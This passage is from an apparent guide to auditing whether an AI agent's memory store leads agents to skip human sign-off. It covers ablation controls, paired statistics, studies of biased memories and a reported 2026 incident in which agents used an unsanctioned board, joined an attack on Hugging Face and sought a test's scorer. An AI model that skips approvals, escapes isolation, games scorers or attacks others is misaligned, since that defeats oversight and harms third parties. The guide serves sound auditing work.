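- Real store: the agent gets notes from a read-only copy of the organization's store.

If $r$ is the share of probes in which the agent skips sign-off, the effect of the stance is

$$\Delta = r_{\text{store}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

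Emptying the store changes several things at once, so the rate with an empty store is a flawed baseline to subtract, even if it seems simpler. One change is that the agent loses useful knowledge. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which researchers replaced an agent's active memory with only a long prompt. The agent's completion rate on tasks that spanned several sessions fell from over 80% to roughly 45%. A purchasing agent without notes may not know how to register a supplier and may give up before ordering anything. Its rate of skipping sign-off would then be zero only because it placed no orders.

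An empty store also shortens the prompt, and work by Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggests that the amount of memory alone may make agents less careful.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, shows how much the choice of control can matter. He gave five models 100 everyday questions, varied only what the assistant remembered about the user, and counted answers that left out critical information. In one condition, the model had written its own notes after an unrelated chat in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers. Compared with a memory that held only basic facts, these notes clearly increased omissions in four of the five models, by 14 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Compared with notes from the same chat without the remark, they clearly increased omissions only in DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 8 points. Much of the remark's apparent effect therefore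 seems to have come from simply having notes about an earlier chat.

The no-memory condition is still worth running because it shows how agents behave without notes. Comparing it with the neutral condition shows how the presence of notes alone affects their behavior.

### Writing the neutral notes

The most precise control replaces only the notes that people have confirmed as expressing the stance, roughly 200 in the purchasing store. Each replacement has the same length, tone and structure as the original. For example, "Split the order in two so neither half needed sign-off. Worth doing whenever approval looks slow" could become "Sent the order in two emails so neither attachment bounced. Worth doing whenever the file looks large." The other 4,800 notes stay as they are, so the agent keeps its supplier addresses and delivery times.

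Replacing the stance notes with notes in favor of sign-off would be a mistake. The auditor would then be measuring the difference between two opposite stances, which is probably larger than the effect of the suspected stance alone.

The agent has to receive the replacement whenever it would have received the original note. A search for notes about urgent pump orders probably won't return one about email attachments, so if the auditor edits the store itself, agents in the neutral condition will receive a different selection of notes. The test software can avoid this by searching the real store and substituting the replacement whenever the search returns a stance note.

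However, this control can only test notes that somebody has already found. If the stance comes from three hundred true notes about approval delays, or from content that coders couldn't see, it will be present in both conditions and the difference between them will be close to zero. The auditor then needs a second neutral store, written from the organization's supplier records and procedures without any of the old text. The two stores will differ in more than the stance, so a positive result is harder to attribute to the stance. It makes sense to use the full replacement to look for an effect and the narrow one to check whether the confirmed stance notes explain it.

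### Biased memories and tool settings

The closest published equivalent of this design is Dabas and colleagues' study of private habits and professional tasks. Its 105 scenarios covered five traits (impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance) in seven professional fields, with three scenarios for each combination. In one scenario, the agent had to merge a large product catalog, and one of its memories was that the user skimmed novels. The agent had to choose the settings for a tool after receiving five or six biased memories, five or six neutral ones matched in length, format and detail, or none beyond the user's name and background.

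For each scenario, Dabas and colleagues listed the settings $P^*$ that mattered for performance, safety, security or regulation. A fixed set of rules identified the settings $D_c$ that changed for the worse under condition $c$, compared with the no-memory run. The degradation rate and the effect were

$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Each rate is an average over five runs of each scenario. Agents with biased memories degraded from 38% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the critical settings, while agents with neutral memories degraded 5% to 12%. The difference between the two conditions ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points across the eight models. The self-reliance scenarios are the most relevant to sign-off because they targeted settings such as approval gates. In those scenarios, the rates were 30% to 76% with biased memories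 and 2% to 12% with neutral ones.

The neutral rates may overstate the harm that neutral memories do. A model doesn't always choose the same settings twice, and the measure counts only changes for the worse, so a second run without memory would probably also show some degradation. Subtracting the neutral rate removes most of this background degradation.

Dabas and colleagues tested whether the memories worked only through words they shared with the task or the tool. The model that wrote the memories could see both, so it could mention "quick" habits when "quick" was also the name of a setting. The researchers reassigned each set of biased memories to a different scenario about the same trait, and checked that the memories contained no words from the new request and no names of the new tool's options. The effect fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 points for GPT-5.4.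 Shared vocabulary thus explained little of the effect for Gemini and over half of it for GPT-5.4, but a substantial effect remained in both.

They also varied the share of biased memories in the 21 impatience scenarios. With only neutral memories, both models degraded 7% of the settings. When a quarter of the memories were biased, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate jumped to 88%, almost the same as when all were biased. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually and reached 31%. For some models, then, one stance note among the few retrieved may have nearly as much effect as a full set.

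Another test used three common memory packages, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem. A simulated user mentioned the habits in conversation, and the software selected what to store and retrieve. With biased memories, GPT-5.4 degraded 35% to 41% of the settings and Gemini 3.1 Pro degraded just over 70%. With neutral memories, the rates stayed between 4% and 11%. The conversations were not quite ordinary, because the simulated user followed handwritten advice on phrasing habits so that they would survive summarizing.

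To study the mechanism, Dabas and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B just before it chose a critical setting. For each of five traits, such as impatience, they instructed the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and used the average difference in activity as the direction for that trait. Biased memories moved the model's activity further along each of these directions than neutral memories did. In 66 scenarios where biased memories had changed the tool call, the researchers pushed the activity back the other way, which restored the correct setting in 49 (74%). This suggests that the model treated a description of somebody's private habits much like an instruction, though they tested the mechanism only in this model.

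An auditor shouldn't expect effects this large from ordinary notes, because the researchers chose scenarios to maximize the effect. A language model wrote each scenario, tried it on GPT-5.2, and revised it over four attempts to increase the damage. The researchers kept the highest-scoring attempt, after people had checked that it was realistic and that the neutral memories were unbiased. They describe the result as a measure of worst-case susceptibility, so it doesn't estimate how often such damage occurs. Each agent also made only one tool call, with one user's memories and no shared store. But a note about avoiding approvals is much more relevant to a purchasing task than a preference for skimming novels is, so agents might be more likely to apply it.

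### Four conditions for a valid ablation

A difference between conditions can also come from a fault in the experiment. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a question-answering system in which several agents divide the work and a store keeps their reasoning for later questions. Their early results suggested that the store improved accuracy. After they corrected faults in the experiment, the gain across eight datasets was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6, so they could no longer detect a benefit. They then derived four requirements for a memory ablation. They were studying accuracy, but the same faults could easily create the appearance of a stance or hide a real one.

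The comparison works only if agents in the memory condition actually read from the store. In all of one research team's earlier comparisons, the store had saved reasoning that no agent ever read, so both conditions had in effect run without memory. The team now sends a test question in each condition and requires the recall step to appear when memory is on and to be absent when it is off. Checking only for its absence isn't enough, because the step would also be absent if somebody forgot to connect the store. A stance auditor can make the same check with the retrieval logs, which should show delivered notes for every run with the real store and none for any run without memory.

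The runs have to be independent. One system retrieved stored reasoning by its similarity to the question, so agents repeating a test found their own earlier answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had an entry in the store. On one dataset, scores rose with every repetition in all six groups of runs. The auditor can prevent this by giving every run a fresh read-only copy of the store and searching the store for the text of the probes beforehand. If an agent in an earlier audit wrote "The pump order is a test", later agents may well behave better than they otherwise would.

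Only the memory may differ between conditions. Son and colleagues at first measured a 37-point gain from memory on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Most of that gain arose because the program that extracted the chosen letter from each answer had been repaired in only one condition. When both conditions used the repaired program, the gain shrank to one point. They recommend comparing the complete requests sent to the model to confirm that they differ in exactly one field, which in a stance audit is the notes.

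This condition is easy to break by accident. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports an ablation in which both versions of an agent had copies of the same saved store, but one lacked the recall tool and its instructions. That is a reasonable way to measure the value of recall as a whole. In a stance audit, however, the instructions themselves could affect how careful an agent is, so it's better to keep them and the tool in both versions and change only what the tool returns.

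Comparing the requests won't reveal differences in timing. Son and colleagues always ran the memory condition first, and 23 runs failed without memory, compared with 7 with it. They couldn't tell whether the order, the time of day or the missing memory was responsible. On a dataset they left out of the total, a server outage caused 17 questions to fail without memory, while one failed with it. Agents with memory scored 7.1 points higher on that dataset when failures counted as wrong answers, but 0.6 points lower when those questions were left out. An auditor should therefore alternate the conditions from one probe to the next and decide before starting how to treat failed runs. If a purchasing agent crashes before placing an order and the auditor counts that as compliance, the agent will appear to follow the sign-off rule more often in the condition with more crashes.

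The last condition is that the effect exceeds the variation between identical runs. For their older data, Son and colleagues put the margin of variation between repeated runs of the same configuration at 9 to 10 points either way. Once they cleared the stored reasoning between runs, the margin shrank to between 0.6 and 1.4 points. The auditor can measure this variation by running the neutral condition twice, and the difference between the two results should be close to zero. Repeated runs on saved copies of the store can also show whether an effect lasts.

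Their final result also shows that a null result may mean little. In the six datasets where they checked, the store could have returned something for only 24% of the questions. On the rest, agents in both conditions worked without recalled material, so memory couldn't have helped. Where recall was possible, accuracy changed by −1.2 points, with an interval from −7.3 to 4.6, which is too wide to show whether memory helped or hurt. Son and colleagues argue that this was almost inevitable, because each benchmark question comes with its own evidence and is unrelated to the others. A stance audit can fail in the same way if its probes never retrieve the relevant notes.

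### A worked estimate

Suppose the auditor runs 200 probes once in each condition. Agents skip sign-off in 28 probes with the real store, 12 with neutral notes and 6 with no memory. The estimated effect of the stance is 8 percentage points, the difference between the real store and neutral notes. Comparing the real store with no memory would give 11 points, but 3 of those points also appear with neutral notes.

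Because both conditions use the same probes, the auditor can compare them probe by probe:

| | Skips sign-off with neutral notes | Requests sign-off with neutral notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skips sign-off with the real store** | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| **Requests sign-off with the real store** | 6 | 166 | 172 |
| **Total** | 12 | 188 | 200 |

In 172 probes the agent did the same thing in both conditions. The estimate depends on the other 28. With the real store, 22 of these changed from requesting sign-off to skipping it ($b$) and 6 changed the other way ($c$). For $n$ probes, the effect and its standard error are

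$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{22 - 6}{200} = 0.08$$

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{28 - 1.28}}{200} \approx 0.026$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 13 points. If the notes made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about four times in a thousand. The auditor can be fairly confident that the real notes increase skipping, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

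Pairing helps because agents are more likely to skip sign-off on some probes than on others. A quote that expires in an hour may lead an agent to skip it whatever notes the agent has, and the paired comparison removes that variation. The gain is modest here, since treating the two conditions as separate samples would give a slightly wider interval of about 2 to 14 points. The gain would be larger if more probes led agents to skip sign-off in both conditions.

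A single run per probe is the minimum, since an agent may act differently the next time. With five runs in each condition, the auditor can calculate the share of runs in which the agent skipped sign-off, take the difference for each probe, and average the differences:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar y_{i,\text{store}} - \bar y_{i,\text{neutral}}\right)$$

The auditor should then calculate the interval from the variation among the $n$ probes. Treating 1,000 runs as 1,000 independent observations would make the interval much too narrow. The same problem arises if the auditor makes 20 versions of each of ten basic probes, by changing the product and the price, and treats all 200 as independent. Son and colleagues handled this kind of grouping in their data with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole datasets at random and then questions within them. An auditor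 can do the same by drawing basic probes and then versions of each.

The auditor can also check the result against the retrieval logs. Suppose retrieval selected at least one stance note for 120 of the 200 probes. Among these, 20 changed towards skipping and 4 changed the other way, an effect of about 13 points. Among the other 80 probes, 2 changed each way, so the effect is zero. The auditor would expect this if the stance notes are responsible, because with the narrow control, agents received the same notes in both conditions for those 80 probes. A clear effect among those 80 would point to a fault in the experiment. The auditor should group the probes by the notes retrieved before the agent acts, since an agent already inclined to skip sign-off might search for notes that support skipping it.

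The auditor chose the probes to reveal the stance, and most real orders are less tempting, so an effect of 8 points doesn't mean that agents skip sign-off on 8% more of the organization's real orders. To estimate the effect on real work, the auditor would have to draw the probes at random from recent orders and would probably need many more of them.

### Choosing the probes

A probe needs to leave the agent room for judgment. If the system prompt repeats the €10,000 rule and the order is for €80,000, agents may request sign-off every time, whatever the notes contain. If the task makes sign-off impossible, they will always skip it. Neither probe can show whether the notes affect what agents do. The auditor can find probes that always give the same result by running small trials with neutral notes, and should settle the final list before seeing any results from the real store.

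Dabas and colleagues offer some evidence on which tasks are sensitive. They had a language model scan 6,062 publicly listed tools for settings that resemble everyday trade-offs, such as "private" or "public" and "high" or "low" priority, and it flagged 10%. They then tried to write biased memories that would change the settings, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools but only 3 of 50 others. A probe is therefore more likely to reveal an attitude to oversight if it offers a choice between "submit for review" and "submit now" than if it asks about the color of a purchase form.

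Agents must also be free to ask a question. A sign-off audit examines whether agents ask a person, so a test that prevents them from asking would be useless. Dabas and colleagues forced a tool call in their main tests. To check whether this had distorted the results, they also allowed conversation in the impatience scenarios. Seven models then asked for clarification in between 1% and 32% of runs, but most runs still went straight to the tool.

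Probes that repeat phrases from the notes can exaggerate the effect, as the reassigned memories showed. But many stores search by meaning, so a probe too different in meaning from the notes may not retrieve any of them. Real past orders are a good starting point for probes because their wording comes from ordinary work. The auditor should change the suppliers, amounts and dates, since the store may hold notes about the original orders.

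A stance is a leaning across different tasks, so 200 versions of an urgent pump order would not establish one. Other probes could ask an agent to word a contract that is close to the threshold for legal review, or to handle an invoice that doesn't quite match the order. Probes that the stance shouldn't affect, such as entering a delivery address correctly, are also useful. If the real store makes agents worse at those too, the notes may be generally confusing them, and the rise in skipped approvals may have little to do with attitudes to sign-off.

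### Effects that cancel, and leanings in the model itself

The average difference can be zero even when the store affects agents, because opposite effects can cancel between types of supplier or between teams. For example, the store might make agents skip sign-off for familiar suppliers and request it more often for new ones. If 14 probes changed in each direction, $\hat\Delta$ would be zero although 28 agents had acted differently. The auditor can compare these 28 changes with the number of changes between two runs of the neutral condition. If the two neutral runs also differ on about 28 probes, randomness alone could explain the changes. If they differ on only eight, the notes are probably changing conduct in both directions. The auditor can then examine familiar and new suppliers separately, preferably with fresh probes, because dividing the same 200 results in enough ways will eventually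 produce a pattern by chance.

A stance may also be present in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same whatever notes the agent receives. If agents skip sign-off in 60 of 200 probes in all three conditions, the store has no measurable effect, but the organization still has a problem. The cause could be the model or the system prompt, and replacing notes won't fix it. Subtracting the neutral condition's rate removes this leaning from the estimate of the store's effect, because both rates include it.

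The effects of the model and the memory store are harder to separate over a longer period. Agents write the notes, so a model that tends to regard approvals as delays may have filled the store with notes that say so. Those notes can then have their own effect on agents, and the ablation measures it correctly, but the model is still their source. If the organization deletes the 200 stance notes and keeps the model, similar notes may gradually return. If a language model writes the neutral notes, it could introduce the same leaning, so people should check them.

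The size of the effect can differ between models. In the experiments by Dabas and colleagues, the same scenarios produced effects more than twice as large in some models as in others. Instructions in the prompt can also change the result without removing the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, its degradation rate with biased memories fell from 50% to 33%, still far above the neutral rate of 7%. The auditor therefore has to test the model and prompt that the organization uses, and repeat the test when either changes.

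After a positive result, the auditor can look for the responsible notes by replaying a case several times, each time leaving out a different retrieved note. Tan, Yao and colleagues did this in *MemAudit* (2026), but they warn that it may work less well when several notes act together.

### Judging influence from transcripts

Running 200 probes five times in each of three conditions requires 3,000 agent runs. It takes much less compute to give a language model the transcript of a finished task and ask which notes influenced the agent. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into a memory tool for programmers. After each turn, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the full exchange and gives every note one of four verdicts: it shaped the work, the agent violated it, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. In the paper's example, a note requires prices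 in whole cents, and the agent enters 12.5 for an order of $12.50. The check marks the note as violated and points to the place in the transcript, even though the agent never mentioned the note.

This works well for a rule that leaves a trace in the output, since anyone can compare 12.5 with 1250. It also applies to past work, including orders that the auditor couldn't safely repeat. In a study with 132 participants, people who used MemoSync judged more accurately how far their notes had affected the finished code. Their average error was 0.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.42 and 0.38 for people who used two simpler memory systems. But MemoSync differed from those systems in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much the transcript check contributed. Zhang and colleagues also report that a language model agreed with people's final labels on 97.5% of 200 items. That was a separate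 model that examined the finished code for the study, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the transcript check.

The main weakness of judging a stance from transcripts is that they show only what happened with the notes in place. If an agent receives "Worth doing whenever approval looks slow" and then skips sign-off, a judge may reasonably conclude that the note shaped the decision, even if the agent would have skipped it anyway. In 6 of the 28 probes where agents skipped sign-off with the real store, they also skipped it with neutral notes, and the transcripts of those 6 could look just like the other 22. A judge is also likely to miss the notes' influence when the stance comes from many harmless notes, since each may have no visible effect when considered alone.

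The judge may not be very independent either. MemoSync uses the same underlying agent for its check and carries over the session's context, so the judge has the same notes in its context. If those notes make skipping sign-off seem normal, the judge may not report it. An auditor can reduce this risk by using a different model and giving it the written policy, but that still won't show what the agent would have done without the notes.

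Transcript judgments are therefore more useful for deciding where to run an ablation than for replacing one. The auditor could apply them to several thousand past orders, find the kinds of task in which stance notes most often seem to shape decisions, and write probes for those tasks. The auditor can then use the ablation results to test the judge. If the judge labels notes as influential about as often in the 6 probes where the agent's decision didn't depend on them as in the 22 where it did, the auditor shouldn't rely much on its judgments of past orders.

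## Testing whether a stance is shared across the organization

In the purchasing example, the ablation found that agents skip sign-off 8 percentage points more often with the real store than with neutral notes. That figure is an average over four teams, so it can't show whether the stance is organization-wide. Suppose each team ran 50 of the 200 probes. Two very different sets of results would give the same average:

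| Team | Shared pattern | Concentrated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds suppliers** | 10 points | 0 points |
| **Negotiates contracts** | 6 points | 0 points |
| **Places orders** | 8 points | 32 points |
| **Checks invoices** | 8 points | 0 points |
| **Average** | 8 points | 8 points |

If the stance is shared across teams, the organization has to deal with the whole store, but if it is concentrated in the ordering team, the organization has a serious problem there and perhaps none elsewhere.

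### How many probes each team needs

With 50 probes, an 8-point effect is a net change of four probes. In the shared pattern, six of the ordering team's probes might change towards skipping sign-off and two might change the other way. The 95% interval then runs from about −3 to 19 points. If the notes made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time. Fifty probes therefore cannot establish an 8-point effect in one team.

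The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of probes. It was about 2.6 points for the full sample of 200, so for a quarter of the sample it is about

$$2.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{200}{50}} = 5.2 \text{ points}$$

To estimate each team's effect as precisely as the full sample's, the auditor needs about 200 probes per team, or 800 in total. An 8-point effect in one team would then have an interval of roughly 3 to 13 points.

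Even with 800 probes, requiring a clear result from every team separately would be too strict. If the true effect is 8 points everywhere, each team has about an 87% chance of an interval wholly above zero, but the chance that all four teams get one is only about 58%. With 50 probes per team, the chance that all four do is about 1%. An auditor who treats every unclear result as "no effect" will therefore tend to mistake an organization-wide stance for a local one.

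An auditor who can run only 50 probes per team can still drop the team with the largest effect and average the other three. In the shared pattern, this leaves about 7 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 13, so one team can't be responsible for the whole effect, though two teams could be. In the concentrated pattern, the remaining average is zero. The ordering team's 32-point effect is also clearly above zero on its own, with an interval from about 18 to 46. But if two probes changed in each direction in the negotiating team, its interval runs from −8 to 8, and the auditor can't be very confident that the notes don't affect that team.

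The teams' effects are hard to compare because the teams do different work. For example, an invoice probe may be less tempting than an urgent pump order. It therefore makes sense to combine probes from each team's own work with some that any team could receive, such as a request to change a supplier's bank details before a manager has replied.

### Agreement between agents

Organizational psychologists have a similar problem when they measure a company's "climate" by asking individuals. James, in *Organizational Climate*, treats shared perceptions as the condition for combining individual scores into a group score. When people disagree, the average of their scores can be misleading, as O'Neill (2017) explains in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*.

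A common measure of agreement within one group is $r_{wg}$. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, set out the method in a technical report, and the *Journal of Applied Psychology* published their article of the same title in 1984. For a single question,

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s_x^2}{\sigma_{EU}^2}, \qquad \sigma_{EU}^2 = \frac{A^2 - 1}{12}$$

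Here $s_x^2$ is the variance of the group's answers, $A$ is the number of points on the scale, and $\sigma_{EU}^2$ is the variance expected if people answered at random, choosing every point equally often. An $r_{wg}$ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the answers are as spread out as random ones. In one of the report's examples, ten judges spread their ratings almost evenly over a five-point scale. The variance was 1.73, against 2.0 for random answers, so $r_{wg}$ was 0.13. Another ten judges, whose ratings clustered near the top of a seven-point scale, had an $r_{wg}$ of 0.94.

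To apply this to agents, the auditor can score each agent's conduct on a five-point scale, from 1 (asks for sign-off before contacting the supplier) to 5 (places the order and never asks). Suppose all 15 ordering agents receive the same probe, and 12 score 4 while three score 5. The variance is 0.17 and $r_{wg}$ is $1 - 0.17/2 = 0.91$, which indicates close agreement. But $r_{wg}$ doesn't show what the agents agree on, since 12 scores of 1 and three of 2 would give the same value.

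A negative $r_{wg}$ can be informative. If seven agents score 1 and eight score 5, the variance is larger than for random answers and $r_{wg}$ is about −1.1. Researchers often reset negative values to zero, which O'Neill warns can discard information. In this example, resetting the value would hide the team's split into two camps.

The version of $r_{wg}$ for several questions is easier to misread because it rises with the number of questions, even if agreement on each question stays the same. If the variance on each question is three quarters of what random answers would give, $r_{wg}$ is 0.25 for one question, 0.40 for two, and 0.77 for ten. The value for ten questions would pass the customary cutoff of 0.70, although the agents' answers are nearly random. An auditor with 50 probes should therefore calculate and examine $r_{wg}$ separately for each probe.

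### Agents that would agree anyway

People in a team usually have different backgrounds, so their agreement needs an explanation. Agents built on one model share their weights, and often much of their prompt, so they can agree closely without ever having read the same note.

Agreement in raw conduct doesn't show whether the store has had an effect. Suppose the 15 ordering agents repeat the probe with neutral notes, and again 12 score 4 and three score 5. $r_{wg}$ is still 0.91, and the store has had no effect. Now suppose that with neutral notes 12 score 3 and three score 4. The real store has moved every agent one step towards skipping sign-off, but $r_{wg}$ is 0.91 in both conditions.

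James and colleagues describe a comparable problem with human judges. If all the judges prefer the socially desirable answer, their ratings will cluster even when they don't truly agree, and $r_{wg}$ will count the clustering as agreement. A model shared among agents can have the same effect.

*Central tendency and matched difference approaches for assessing interrater agreement* offers a partial remedy, which is to compare agreement in actual groups with agreement in pseudo-groups of randomly drawn individuals. An auditor could shuffle the 60 agents into four pseudo-teams and recalculate $r_{wg}$ on probes that all teams receive. If the real teams agree no more than the pseudo-teams, team membership explains little of the agreement. The remaining agreement could come from the store or from the model, and shuffling can't separate the two.

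The same ambiguity affects reports from people who run agents. *All My Agents Became the Same Person* (2026) describes agents with different jobs that all reached the same conclusion, apparently because they read each other's notes, bulletin boards and status reports. The post is an unverified anecdote with no data. It doesn't compare these agents with others that lacked the shared notes, so the underlying model may have led them to that conclusion anyway.

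The auditor should therefore calculate agreement on the effect of the store. For agent $i$, that effect is

$$d_i = \bar y_{i,\text{store}} - \bar y_{i,\text{neutral}}$$

where each $\bar y$ is the share of probes in which the agent skips sign-off. Any leaning that the agent shows equally in both conditions cancels out. The auditor can then compare the spread of the 60 effects with the spread between two runs of the neutral condition. If the two spreads are about the same and the average effect is clearly above zero, the agents have probably shifted by similar amounts. Similar effects that are all close to zero would be agreement too, but there would be no stance to share.

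Putting these differences into the $r_{wg}$ formula would be a mistake because almost any team would seem to agree. On the five-point scale, a difference can take nine values, from −4 to 4, which raises the variance for random answers to 6.67, but real differences mostly lie close to zero.

### Comparing teams with the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), measures how much of the variation between individuals goes with the group they belong to. James describes estimating it from a one-way analysis of variance, which separates differences between groups from differences within them. For teams of equal size,

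$$ICC(1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

Here $k$ is the number of agents in a team, $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the team averages, and $MS_W$ is the average variance within teams. The auditor uses each agent's effect $d_i$ instead of its raw conduct. The first two rows of the table below assume that effects within each team have a standard deviation of 8 points. In the last row, four agents in every team shift by 30 points and the other 11 don't shift at all.

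| Pattern | Average effect | Standard deviation within teams | ICC(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared** (10, 6, 8, 8) | 8 points | 8 points | −0.03 |
| **Concentrated** (0, 0, 32, 0) | 8 points | 8 points | 0.80 |
| **Scattered** (8, 8, 8, 8) | 8 points | 14 points | −0.07 |

The small negative values amount to zero. Psychologists who study team climates usually hope for a higher ICC(1), because it means that teams differ and membership matters. Here, a high value is evidence against an organization-wide stance, because it shows that the store affects some teams much more than others.

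A value near zero isn't enough to show that a stance is shared, because the scattered pattern also produces it, as would a memory store that affected no agents. The auditor also has to consider the average effect and the spread within teams. If the pattern is scattered, the next step would be to find out what the four affected agents in each team have in common, which might be a supplier, a region or a line in their prompts.

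These calculations need a separate estimate for every agent. With 50 probes in two conditions, 60 agents require 6,000 runs, and each agent's effect still has a standard error of around 5 points. Adding agents also doesn't make up for having too few probes, because 15 agents with the same model, prompt and notes are in effect one agent run 15 times. Their agreement adds little evidence about tasks that the probes don't cover.

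### The exchange test

Team-level effects show where the leaning appears but not why. In the concentrated pattern, the ordering team may be the only one that receives the stance notes, or the only one whose role makes agents act on them. An exchange test can separate these explanations by giving one team's agents another team's notes.

All four teams use one store, so "another team's notes" means the notes that retrieval selected for that team. The auditor takes these notes from the retrieval logs and swaps them in the test environment. It's best to swap only the notes that mention sign-off and let agents keep their own factual notes. Otherwise an invoice agent might behave differently because it no longer knows how to open an invoice. Each combination needs its own neutral version, and both teams have to run probes that make sense for either role.

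The table shows three hypothetical results for the ordering and invoice teams. Each figure is the effect in percentage points compared with neutral notes.

| Result | Ordering agents, ordering notes | Ordering agents, invoice notes | Invoice agents, ordering notes | Invoice agents, invoice notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the notes** | 32 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| **Follows the role** | 32 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
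| **Needs both** | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the leaning follows the notes, the invoice team has been unaffected only because its agents haven't retrieved the ordering team's notes. A change to the search settings could quickly spread the stance. If the leaning follows the role, either team's notes can produce it, but only in ordering agents, perhaps because their prompt tells them to keep orders moving. Changing the prompt may then fix it. If the leaning depends on both the notes and the role, changing either would remove most of the effect.

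Exchanging notes between teams is less useful when the stance is shared, because if every team receives stance notes and responds to them, the effects will be much the same after the exchange. The auditor can instead give the store to fresh agents that have the same tools but a plain prompt, no assigned role and no other material from earlier sessions. If they lean the same way, the store is enough to produce the stance. If they don't, the explanation may involve the role prompts or private notes that the original agents kept outside the store.

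The remaining exchange is to replace the model, again with a neutral condition. There are several possible results:

- The new model shows a similar effect, so the stance doesn't depend on the original model.
- The new model shows little or no effect, so the notes work only in combination with certain models. The store still has a problem, because the organization uses the original model.
- Agents on the original model skip sign-off often even with neutral notes, and agents on the new model don't. That part of the leaning follows the model.

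A result from one replacement model is weak evidence of a general rule, because the models Dabas and colleagues tested differed widely in how strongly they responded to the same memories.

### Collective bias without a shared store

An exchange test assumes that the leaning comes from the notes, the role or the model, but it could also arise while agents interact. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied this in groups that usually had 24 agents. At each step, the software paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they differed. The prompt contained no information about a wider group. Each agent's only memory was a private record of its last five interactions, including both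 players' choices and the resulting points.

All the groups settled on one name, and those built on three of the four models did so within about 15 "population rounds", each made up of many such pairings. Choosing between the letters Q and M, agents with empty memories showed no significant preference, but groups built on each model still tended to settle on one letter more often than the other.

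Ashery and colleagues traced the start of this bias in agents built on Llama-3.1-70B. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn. After one pairing, they almost always kept a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so the overall choice stayed balanced. By the third turn, M's share had risen to 56.3% because of how the agents responded to repeated failures. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed in the opposite order returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents then met M more often in successful pairings, which reinforced the bias.

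The bias was therefore absent from individual agents only when their memories were empty. It depended on a tendency of the model that appeared after particular experiences. An audit that tests each agent alone with an empty memory can therefore miss a bias that the same agents will develop together.

A small group could also sometimes change an established convention. When the researchers added agents that always used the other name, the share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. These percentages are weak evidence about purchasing agents, because one letter has no practical advantage over another, while sign-off has a purpose.

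These results show that agents can form a common leaning by interacting, without a persistent shared store. An auditor who finds the same leaning in several teams should therefore also check whether their agents exchange messages directly. Every group used a single model, so the results may not hold for groups that mix models.

The interpretation is also disputed. One critique claimed that such behavior cannot be distinguished by observation from data leakage, so the models may be reproducing something from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) acknowledges that more work is needed and points to further preliminary results. Leakage might explain why agents know how to reach a convention, but it seems less able to explain why one arbitrary letter wins more often than another.

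### Inferring shared motives from messages

An incident in July 2026 provides a much larger record of agents influencing one another. OpenAI meant to keep agents apart during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The board worked somewhat like a shared memory store, since messages remained available after the agents that wrote them stopped running.

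METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why the agents joined. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning text that agents produced before acting. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could often see what an agent had read before it changed its plans.

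Nobody could read all the transcripts, so the investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search them for 12 kinds of behavior. The model wrote an explanation for each relevant passage and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

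The figures on motives cover a smaller group of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the test's automated scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **A solution to the task, or records of other attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Opportunistic exploration** | 44 |
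| **An assignment from another agent, or division of labor** | 25 |
| **Resetting the software they had been told to attack** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled about 60% of agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.

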